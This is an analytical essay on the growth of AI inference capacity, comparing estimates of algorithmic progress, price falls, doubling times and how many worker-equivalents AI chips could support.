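Some much higher figures for software progress, up to 60x a year, measure the fall in compute needed for training. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability falls. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and uses the same method as the price studies, but with training compute in place of price.

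The median trend is a 16x fall per year. An average weighted towards the scores with better data is 57x, rounded to 60x in the title. The trends for single scores range from 2x to about 30,000x. The 30,000x trend begins with Grok 3, which was trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar score about a week later with far less, a difference too large to come from one week of discoveries. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, reduces the weighted average to 44x but leaves the median at 16x. MIRI's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

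Older estimates were lower. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had fallen about 3x a year from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated 3x a year, and a second study by Ho and colleagues estimated 6x. Ho's best guess in 2026, covering all stages of training, was 10x. The last column of the table applies the square-root argument to each figure to roughly estimate the saving in running costs.

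| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in training compute per year | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training | 3x (1.5x to 64x) | 1.7x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 3x (2x to 40x) | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 6x (2x to 50x) | 2.4x |
| Ho, 2026 | all training, best guess | 10x (2x to 50x) | 3.2x |
| MIRI, median | catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16x | 4.0x |
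| MIRI, weighted average | catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 57x | 7.5x |

Catching up with the best models is easier than advancing beyond them, because a follower knows that the goal is possible, may know how others reached it, and can train on a better model's answers (distillation). Figures for the follower's training compute normally exclude the compute used to train the better model, so distillation appears to reduce compute by a very large amount. MIRI counts this as real progress, because existing models will help to train future ones. That is reasonable for predicting how soon smaller companies will match today's best models. It is much less useful for estimating how far the leaders could go with a fixed amount of compute, which is what matters for a software feedback loop.

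Even the lower figures may combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the experiments, gives a gain of over 20,000x for a modern transformer. A developer who adopted the transformer once and then only trained larger models would appear to make rapid software progress every year. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarises the study, most of the other innovations tested gave small gains that didn't grow with scale and totalled less than 10x.

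*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against taking comfort from the similarity of several well-known estimates, which fall between 3x and 4x a year but measure different quantities. Ho and colleagues' 3x concerns training and partly reflects larger training runs. A figure of about 4x from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also concerns training and may include gains that depend on new hardware. The 3x from *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of running models.

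The article also breaks down the well-documented fall in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in early 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open project, spent $73, about 600 times less, to train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The article's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, code better suited to the hardware 2.5x and better data 8x. The three factors other than cheaper hardware multiply to a 100-fold gain, or 1.9x a year.

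A large cut in training compute doesn't always make answers cheaper. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, does better on tests and took about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of progress close to MIRI's higher estimate. But it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens, so each answer costs more.

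## Combining the two rates into a doubling time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, March 2025) multiplies estimated growth in inference compute of 2.5x a year by estimated gains in inference efficiency of 10x a year. Together these would let the AI population grow 25x a year, doubling every 2.6 months. With current inputs, and with each improvement counted only once, the central estimate is about 7.5x a year, or a doubling every 4.1 months.

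MacAskill and Moorhouse use the figure of 25x a year to argue that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. They seem to be comparing percentages, since 2,400 per cent growth is 600 times 4 per cent growth. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only about 80. At 7.5x a year, AI labour would still double about 50 times as fast as human research effort, so their broader argument holds even at a much lower growth rate.

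### Where the 25x comes from

The 10x figure is based on two prices. In late November 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that scored 64.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. By early 2025, the cloud provider Nebius charged $0.02 per million input tokens and $0.06 per million output tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that scored 73.0 per cent. Nebius's input and output prices average $0.04, a 500-fold drop from OpenAI's price.

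MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a fall over "less than 3 years", or around 10x a year, but the two prices are only about 2.3 years apart, which makes the rate about 15x a year. The fall also slowed, from about 26x a year up to September 2024, when Llama 3.1 8B cost about 6.5 cents on average, to about 2.6x a year afterwards. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a similar drop from Stanford's AI Index, from $20 to $0.07 between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19x a year. That figure starts from the same price, so it adds little independent evidence.

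MacAskill and Moorhouse support the 2.5x figure in two ways. They cite Epoch AI's finding that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew 2.3x a year from 2019, and assume that the share used for inference stayed constant. They also reason from revenue. If AI companies' revenue grows 2x a year, their margins stay fixed and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, then inference compute grows 2 × 1.35 = 2.7x a year. This uses the bottom of their 2x to 3x range for revenue growth, and the top would give about 4x.

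MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that even 25x may be too low. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add another 3x a year in efficiency. Including that gain, effective training compute grows 30x a year instead of 10x, and the AI population grows 2.5 × 30 = 75x a year, doubling every 1.9 months.

The extra factor of 3 is hard to justify alongside a measured price fall. The version of Llama 3.1 8B being sold had already gone through post-training, so the price fall already includes any effect of that training on its MMLU score. The case for the extra factor is stronger for abilities that MMLU doesn't test, such as using tools. But many post-training methods make a model use more inference compute. If a method makes each copy reason for three times as long, fewer copies can run on the same chips.

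### How cheaper chips get counted twice

Suppose a company spends the same amount on rented computing every year, never improves its software and keeps its markup constant. New chips supply 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, so the company can do 1.5 times as many tasks, and the price of each task falls by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the growth in compute by the fall in price gives 2.25x, although output grew only 1.5x.

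The 25x estimate contains the same error, because its 10x is a fall in price. The revenue calculation already multiplies revenue growth by 1.35 to allow for cheaper computing, and the estimate then multiplies the result by a price fall that cheaper computing helped to cause.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also have a theoretical argument for the 10x, which avoids this problem because it concerns compute instead of money. Training compute grows 4.5x a year and better methods make it 3x as effective each year, so effective training compute grows 13.5x a year. If each doubling of effective training compute halves the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, that requirement falls by more than 10x a year. However, they also derive a weaker square-root relationship in a footnote. Under that relationship, the requirement falls by only 3.7x a year, close to the software gain of about 3x that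 Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices.

Removing the double count makes a modest difference. Dividing 25x by the 1.49x yearly gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured leaves 17x, a doubling every 2.9 months. Most of the gap between 25x and 7.5x has another cause. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, a 10x price fall is still 6.7x, more than twice the measured software gain. Thinner margins and models that do better on tests than at work could explain some of the remaining difference, but neither lets a chip do more work.

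### Two consistent calculations

An analyst can avoid the double count by staying in computing power throughout or in money throughout. Let C be inference compute, c the compute one task needs, S the money spent on inference compute and h the computing power a dollar buys. Then C = S × h. If m is the markup, the price of a task is p = c × m ÷ h. The number of tasks is therefore:

tasks = C ÷ c = (S × m) ÷ p

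S × m is what customers pay, so there are two equivalent formulas for growth:

growth in tasks = compute growth × compute efficiency gain

growth in tasks = growth in customers' spending × price fall

Customers' spending is often unknown, so an analyst may use spending on chips instead. This works only if markups are constant. If markups shrink by a factor of 1.5, using chip spending makes the result of the second formula 1.5 times too high.

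The first formula uses Epoch AI's figure of 2.5x a year for growth in the computing power of newly sold chips, and the central estimate of 3x for the software gain. For the second, dividing 2.5x by 1.49x implies that spending on chips grows about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures support this, with totals of about $38.5 billion for the last quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion for the last quarter of 2025, growth of 1.6x. The price fall is 5x to 10x in Gundlach and colleagues' data and 13x in Epoch AI's newer report. All the results in the table except the last two rows are new calculations from these published rates.

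| Calculation | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth 2.5x × efficiency gain 3x | 7.5x | 4.1 months |
| Spending growth 1.7x × price fall 5x | 8.4x | 3.9 months |
| Spending growth 1.7x × price fall 10x | 17x | 2.9 months |
| Spending growth 1.7x × price fall 13x | 22x | 2.7 months |
| Agent capacity of new chips 3.3x × efficiency gain 3x | 9.9x | 3.6 months |
| Agent capacity of all chips 4.6x × efficiency gain 3x | 13.8x | 3.2 months |
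| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2.5x × 10x | 25x | 2.6 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, with post-training gains | 75x | 1.9 months |

Falling markups could explain why the money calculation gives higher results. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect of competition by dividing the fall in price of the best models by that of the best open models, which gives about 1.2x a year on the science test and 2.5x on competition mathematics. Removing these factors from the price falls brings the money calculation down to about 8x on both tests. This doesn't independently confirm the 7.5x, because the 3x software gain comes from the same open-model prices. If closed models got cheaper faster because their developers cut margins, about 8x is right, but if their developers improved software faster than open developers did, the true figure for closed models is nearer the top of the range.

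The 22x is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's result, although it uses a steeper price fall and counts cheaper chips only once. Epoch AI's 13x price fall is an average over tests on which prices fell at quite different rates. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports falls of 39 to 43 per cent a quarter on game puzzles and 50 to 52 per cent on mathematics, which compound to about 7x to 9x and 16x to 19x a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that costs fell faster on tests without randomised elements, a sign that developers had trained for some of them. The slower rates are probably a better guide to paid work, and they are within the 5x to 10x range.

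A single company's AI workforce can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending in 2026 is growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x a year at Anthropic. If prices also fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, OpenAI's AI workforce would grow 15x to 30x a year and Anthropic's 20x to 40x, assuming constant markups and a constant share of spending on inference. So 25x a year might be right for a leading developer for a year or two, but it is too high for the world, where spending grows more slowly.

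### Using serving capacity instead of computing power

Computing power understates how much agent work the newest chips can do. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in the year to mid-2026. Multiplying that by the 3x software gain gives 13.8x a year, or a doubling every 3.2 months. This calculation is correct if the 3x measures the reduction in the number of chips of the same type that a task needs.

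The 3x may also include savings from larger memories and faster links between chips, and those improvements account for much of the 4.6x. Shorter number formats cause a similar overlap, because Epoch AI's capacity index rates chips higher for supporting them and the software estimate includes the savings from using them.

The overlap can be at most about 1.8x, because agent capacity grew about 1.8 times as much as peak computing power. If the 3x included all of that difference, the true software gain would be 1.7x, and the workforce would have grown 4.6 × 1.7 = 7.8x, doubling every four months. The workforce therefore grew between 7.8x and 13.8x that year. Growth was probably in the upper part of that range if the software gain carries over to agents, since the 3x comes from short exam questions that need little memory. It is uncertain whether the gain carries over, because no comparable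 estimate exists for long agent sessions.

The 4.6x is also a poor basis for a projection. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* puts B300 and GB300 systems at about 47 per cent of all agent capacity in mid-2026. The GB300 first appears in Epoch AI's spending data in the second quarter of 2025, so nearly half the capacity came from chips that had just gone on sale when the year began. Using the 3.3x growth in newly sold capacity instead gives 9.9x a year and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

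### How errors in the inputs affect the result

The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the growth factor, so it changes less than the inputs do. If the software gain is 2x instead of 3x, yearly growth drops by a third, from 7.5x to 5x, but the doubling time lengthens by a quarter. The table gives the doubling time in months for the plausible range of software gains.

| Hardware growth per year | Software gain 2x | Software gain 3x | Software gain 5x |
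|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x, computing power | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 3.3x, agent capacity of new chips | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 4.6x, agent capacity of all chips | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The doubling times of the slowest and fastest entries differ by a factor of two, but because growth compounds, they correspond to growth of 5x and 23x a year. A thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years at the slowest rate and 2.2 years at the fastest.

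A rough error range follows from the published intervals. Gundlach and colleagues' 90 per cent interval for software progress on the science test, 1.5x to 6.8x, extends about 0.74 on either side of its centre in natural logarithms. Epoch AI's January 2026 interval for the growth of chip sales, 2.7x to 4.1x, extends about 0.21, and the newer 2.5x estimate may have a similar margin. If the two errors are independent, the combined margin is:

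√(0.74² + 0.21²) = 0.77

This corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, so the central estimate of 7.5x a year has a range of 3.5x to 16x, or a doubling time of 6.7 to 3.0 months. More than 90% of the variance comes from the software gain, so a better measurement of efficiency would narrow the range far more than better chip data would. The range includes only statistical error, not the choice between computing power and serving capacity or the possibility that progress on exams differs from progress at work.

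The chip figure has little effect on the money calculation. Across the 90 per cent interval that Epoch AI gives for performance per dollar, the implied growth in spending ranges only from 1.5x to 1.8x. The age of the capability matters much more. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a new capability at first falls about 66 per cent a quarter, slowing to 32 per cent after two years, which is equivalent to 75x and then 4.7x a year. Combined with 1.7x growth in spending, the slower rate gives 8x a year. The faster rate would give more than 120x, but it applies only while a capability is new, which is less than a year.

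Epoch AI's report suggests that the first company to reach a new capability may charge extra until competitors arrive, though Pplware notes that the study doesn't test this. If companies do this, part of the early fall in price is a shrinking markup, and multiplying that fall by chip spending would greatly overstate the growth in the number of new, highly capable workers.

### Comparing the estimate with tokens processed

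Token volumes provide a check that doesn't depend on benchmark prices. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. It also cited an estimate by the technology newsletter Exponential View that all providers together were processing 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both totals had been growing about 10x a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months.

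The growth in tokens processed supports the view that AI use is growing much faster than the stock of chips. It falls between the 7.5x and 17x that the two consistent calculations give, but it can't show which is closer, because tokens processed measure use and the calculations estimate capacity. Epoch AI's article puts growth in the capacity to serve a fixed model at 3.4x a year, and tokens grew by about three times that factor. The gap matches the 3x software gain but doesn't confirm it, because companies could also have produced it by keeping their chips busier, moving chips from training to inference or serving smaller models that do worse work.

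Companies may have plenty of room to use their chips more heavily. If Nvidia's newest racks at the end of 2025 had all run Kimi K2.6, the world's 5 billion tokens a second would have used only about 3 to 8 per cent of their estimated capacity, depending on the length of the inputs. Actual use was surely higher, since many leading models are larger than Kimi K2.6 and some chips were training models. Even so, the calculation suggests that use could grow faster than capacity for some time without any gain in efficiency.

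The work done per token also changes. If answers doubled in length each year, for example, a 10x yearly increase in tokens would provide only 5x as many answers, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. Agents also complicate the count by resending long contexts at every step. Google's total very likely includes input tokens, so a shift towards longer inputs would raise it even if the models wrote no more than before. Epoch AI calculates that if Google's requests had eight input tokens for every output token, its models would be writing only about 130 million tokens a second.

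The mix of models is changing too. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid for tokens fell from $1.15 per million in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent. A business with a constant budget would have got 1.7 times as many tokens in September as in March. Its AI workforce would have grown by the same factor if the cheaper models did the same jobs equally well, and by less if it gave them easier jobs or accepted worse results.

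Use can also rise quickly when people adopt a new tool. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace, use would grow about 4,000x in a year, far more than chips and software together could support across the whole industry.

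## Converting computing power into a number of workers

A doubling time of about four months describes how fast the AI workforce grows, but a forecast also needs a starting size. The usual way to estimate one is to divide two numbers of tokens:

worker-equivalents = tokens served per day ÷ tokens in one person's day of work

The number of tokens AI systems produce can be estimated from chips or traffic. The number of tokens equivalent to one worker's output is harder to estimate because people don't work in tokens, and reasonable choices differ by a factor of more than 30.

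### Seven million workers at OpenAI

In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could already do. Using press reports, they estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips, with 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, running models. At full speed, these 480,000 could do roughly 8 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations a day. They assumed that chips running models reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak, which left about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. They combined the number of tokens this could produce with a second estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic, and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

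The first estimate of the tokens in a workday uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

But a token of human thought may not be equivalent to a GPT-5 token. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, but it may need many more to find a bug. The second method therefore uses software tasks that METR has timed people doing. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. Eight such tasks take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

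Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median implies that each worker uses about 2.7 million tokens per workday, near the middle of the range from METR's tasks. The thinking-speed method therefore seems to have affected the top of the interval more than the median. The top is 750 times the bottom, so the median is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

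### Reusing the training chips, and counting brains

Earlier estimates started from the computing power that developers used to train a model, because they can then run copies of it on the same chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so the chips did about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, they could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second each.

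The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens for T seconds, its chips do 6 × N × D ÷ T FLOP a second. A copy that writes s tokens a second needs 2 × N × s. Dividing the first by the second gives:

copies = 3 × D ÷ (T × s)

Davidson's assumptions imply 10 trillion training tokens, which gives the figure of 300,000 copies. If the next model trains on ten times as much text in the same time, the company can run ten times as many copies, however large the model is. Davidson therefore projected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. In October 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used similar reasoning to predict that the training clusters of about 2027 could run millions of copies.

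This method ignores chips that weren't part of the training run. It also assumes that chips do as much arithmetic when running a model as when training it, although memory often slows them down when the model is generating text. Converting copies into workers also depends on how many tokens equal a person's daily thinking. At 10 tokens a second, 300,000 copies generate about 260 billion tokens a day. That equals the work of 1.1 million people if each person's daily thinking is 240,000 tokens, but only 96,000 people if it is 2.7 million.

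Other early estimates divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch AI puts at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than the token-based estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. Part of the remaining gap arises because the brain calculation covers 24 hours a day, while the token calculation counts eight-hour workdays. Counted in workdays, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, one twentieth of 7 million. This comparison is still uncertain because nobody has a reliable figure for the brain's computing power.

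### Counting agents that run at the same time

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise a newer Epoch AI estimate that counts agents instead of workers. They define an agent as a single continuous session of the kind of model that powers Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, because a shortage of it limits how many chips companies can make. It converts projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalents, then multiplies that by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once.

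Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports a result of 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. For one open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li and Bye give about 1.9 billion, which is 11 to 58 times the frontier figure.

The two figures differ because a frontier model session uses far more hardware. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 ran 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at once in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark. If Epoch AI used that result, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents, and the frontier figures would mean only about one to five agents per chip.

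The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is probably too high for long sessions, because inputs in AA-AgentPerf are only about a third as long as those in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions. The frontier figure could be too low, because Epoch AI's method also uses the cost of an agent-hour. If that cost comes from list prices, it includes developers' profit margins, which would make each agent seem to need more hardware than it does.

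The estimate for 2027 covers the world's new chips over three years, including those that will train models. The earlier estimate of 7 million covers one company's inference chips in 2025, so the later figure is not an update of it. The units also differ, since a running session may do more or less than a person would in the same time.

Agents and employees can at least be compared by hours worked. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees. With this conversion, Li and Bye get the equivalent of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees for frontier models and 8 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

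Some informal estimates treat each agent running at once as one full-time worker. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from a personal website, starts with the equivalent of 6 million H200s and assigns 60 per cent of them to inference. That is 450,000 servers of eight chips, each producing 1,500 tokens a second after an allowance for idle time. At 100 tokens a second per agent, they can run about 6.8 million agents at once. The article calls these 6.8 million digital employees who work 40 hours a week. But if the agents worked in shifts around the clock, the same servers could support about 28 million such employees. The article also divides the industry's revenue by the price of 160 hours of tokens a month and gets about 8 million. The similar totals don't confirm each other, because the first counts agents running at once and the second counts 40-hour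 employees.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates the number of workers from costs. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did work that would take a person 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of labour. That was about half the hourly cost of an H100 on Amazon's cloud. Milkweed concludes that the equivalent of 4 million H100s, Nvidia's installed total at the end of 2024, could do 8 million hours of work every hour, and compares this with a billion knowledge workers. The fairer figure for that comparison is 34 million full-time workers, because the chips can run all week and people work less than a quarter of it. The calculation also assumes that the model's whole price pays for chips. If half was profit, the chips could support twice as many workers.

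| Estimate | Chips included | Published count | Full-time workers, 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain equivalents | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 100,000 | 490,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 7 million | 10 million |
| Milkweed | Nvidia's installed chips, end of 2024 | 8 million | 34 million |
| 01.me, from chips | the world's inference chips, early 2026 | 6.8 million | 28 million |
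| Li and Bye, frontier models | chips from memory shipped 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million | 140 to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | chips from memory shipped 2025 to 2027 | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

Epoch AI's 7 million rises to 10 million because OpenAI's chips also run at weekends.

### Which choices move the answer most

The table shows how much a head count changes when an analyst varies one choice and keeps the others fixed. Several of the choices overlap, so multiplying the factors would exaggerate the uncertainty.

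| Choice | Options | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in a workday | included or left out | 59x |
| Context length | 128,000 or 8,000 input tokens per request | 40x |
| Output tokens in a workday | 8 million or 240,000 | 33x |
| Speed of each agent | 20 or 180 tokens a second | 9x |
| Hours worked | 40 or 168 a week | 4.2x |
| Success rate | 50 or 100 per cent | 2x |

The first row comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Milkweed quotes METR's finding that agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an average eight-hour run. If such a run were worth a workday, dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by the output tokens alone would give 38 million workers, while dividing by input and output tokens together would give 640,000. Either divisor can be right, provided it counts the same kinds of token as the 19 trillion figure.

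Most of what agents read is text they have already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, come from cached prompts. Dividing all of these tokens by a tokens-per-workday figure that excludes cached text would give nearly seven times too many workers.

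Longer contexts also reduce how many tokens the chips can output. If each worker outputs 2.7 million tokens per workday, Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's newest racks running Kimi K2.6 imply capacity for 640 million workers at 8,000 input tokens per request, 190 million at 25,000 and 16 million at 128,000. The last figure underestimates capacity for agents that can reuse their cache.

Speed matters most when the published figure is a number of agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports how many agents a system can run at minimum speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. A chip can run more agents if each runs more slowly, so a larger number may not mean more work. The next table shows how many workdays one agent would complete in 24 hours if it wrote without pausing. Real agents do less because they wait for tools.

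| Tokens per second | At 240,000 tokens per workday | At 2.7 million | At 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 21.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 180 | 64.8 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

One agent can therefore count as anything from a fifth of a worker to 65 workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* avoids some of this ambiguity by giving the number of copies and their speed separately. It projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies that think at 50 times human speed. In thinking time, that equals 50 million people who never stop, or 210 million who work 40 hours a week. The fast copies would be more useful than that many people for work in which each step depends on the one before, because adding workers doesn't make such work go faster.

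Token use also varies from one attempt to the next. In *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, Lee cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold. Suppose nine attempts take 1 million tokens each and a tenth takes 30 million. The typical attempt takes 1 million, but the number of workers the chips can support depends on the average, which is 3.9 million. Energy use also depends on how developers organise an agent. In experiments at the Korean university KAIST, an agent that repeatedly revised its answers used 136.5 times as much chip energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions in parallel used less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67 to 82 per cent.

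Failed attempts use tokens without producing work. If a model succeeds half the time and someone can recognise the failures, a completed workday takes 5.4 million tokens instead of 2.7 million, and the count of OpenAI's AI workers falls from 7 million to 3.5 million. The cost data behind Milkweed's estimate come from tasks that models could complete reliably, so the estimate largely leaves failures out.

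Multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight may also understate what a day-long project needs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR gave each of six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, but GPT-5, the model behind the 7 million estimate, made no real progress. So on this task, GPT-5 did not match one worker's output with a $10,000 budget.

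The time people have to check AI work also limits the workforce. If a person needs an hour to check each AI workday, 7 million AI workers would keep 875,000 people busy full time. A company with 10,000 checkers could use the output of only 80,000 AI workers, even if its chips could run more.

### When errors in the conversion affect growth

An error in the estimated number of tokens per workday cancels out of the growth rate only if the estimate is off by the same factor every year. Suppose a company serves 100 trillion tokens a day, 40 per cent of them cached, and a year later serves 1,000 trillion a day, 85 per cent of them cached. An analyst who divided total tokens by the same number of tokens per workday in both years would find that the workforce grew 10x, doubling every 3.6 months. But uncached tokens grew only from 60 to 150 trillion a day. If a workday always takes the same number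 of uncached tokens, the workforce grew 2.5x, doubling every 9.1 months.

Something like this is happening on OpenRouter. Tom's Hardware reports that agents' token use rose 14x in the six months to August 2026, while people's rose 2.8x, and that cached tokens made up nearly all of the relative growth.

Brain-equivalent counts, by contrast, understate growth. They divide computing power by the same 10¹⁵ FLOP a second every year, so they grow only as fast as computing power and exclude software gains. Such a count for the world's chips would have grown 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. With a software gain of 3x, the number of workers those chips could support would have grown 7.8x.

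At the central growth rate of 7.5x a year, consistently overestimating the head count by a factor of ten makes the workforce appear to reach a given size about 14 months too early. Epoch AI's interval, from 400,000 to 300 million, spans about 3.3 years of growth.

### The counts beside human workers

01.me and Milkweed both estimate that the world has about 1 billion knowledge workers. OpenAI's 10 million full-time equivalents in 2025 equal 1 per cent of that total. The frontier-model estimate for chips built with memory shipped through 2027 equals 14 to 70 per cent of it, or 1.4 to 7 times the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. These figures compare hours or tokens on tasks that AI can do, and they don't mean that AI could fill the same share of jobs.

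These comparisons also include capacity that companies may not use. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20 per cent of the projected computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If revenue at the leading developers keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless prices fall or demand grows faster, many of the agents the chips could run will have no paying work.

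AI research is a much smaller field, so the same number of AI workers would matter more there. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies employed about 10,000 people in 2025, not all of them researchers. OpenAI's 7 million AI workers would outnumber them 700 to one, or 40 to one at the bottom of the interval. By the central estimate, 1 per cent of OpenAI's inference capacity could supply 70,000 workers for the research tasks that its models can do.

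## Testing whether a fixed capability level is the right unit

The central estimate of 7.5x growth a year, or a doubling every 4.1 months, is for workers of fixed ability. But many users switch to a better model when one comes out, even if it costs more per task. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the highest of any model. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Yet its tokens were cheaper than those of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

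If users always switch to the newest model, the number of workers follows a different formula:

growth in newest-model workers = growth factor of inference compute ÷ growth factor of the newest model's compute per task

The table assumes that inference compute grows 2.5x a year, the compute efficiency gain is 3x, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.

| What users do each year | Growth in workers | Doubling time |
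|---|---|---|
| Stay at a fixed capability level | 7.5x | 4.1 months |
| Switch to a newer model that needs the same compute per task | 2.5x | 9.1 months |
| Switch to a newer model that costs the same money per task | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Switch to a newer model that needs twice the compute per task | 1.25x | 37 months |

### The rising cost of running benchmarks

The cost of running benchmarks has behaved roughly as in the third row, or worse. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year, but the cost of running each test, regardless of the score, stayed flat or rose. The average cost of the software-repair test remained roughly constant, though running some models on it cost thousands of dollars. They think the savings went into larger models and longer reasoning. Their data leave out newer tests with long contexts or agents, which cost even more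 to run.

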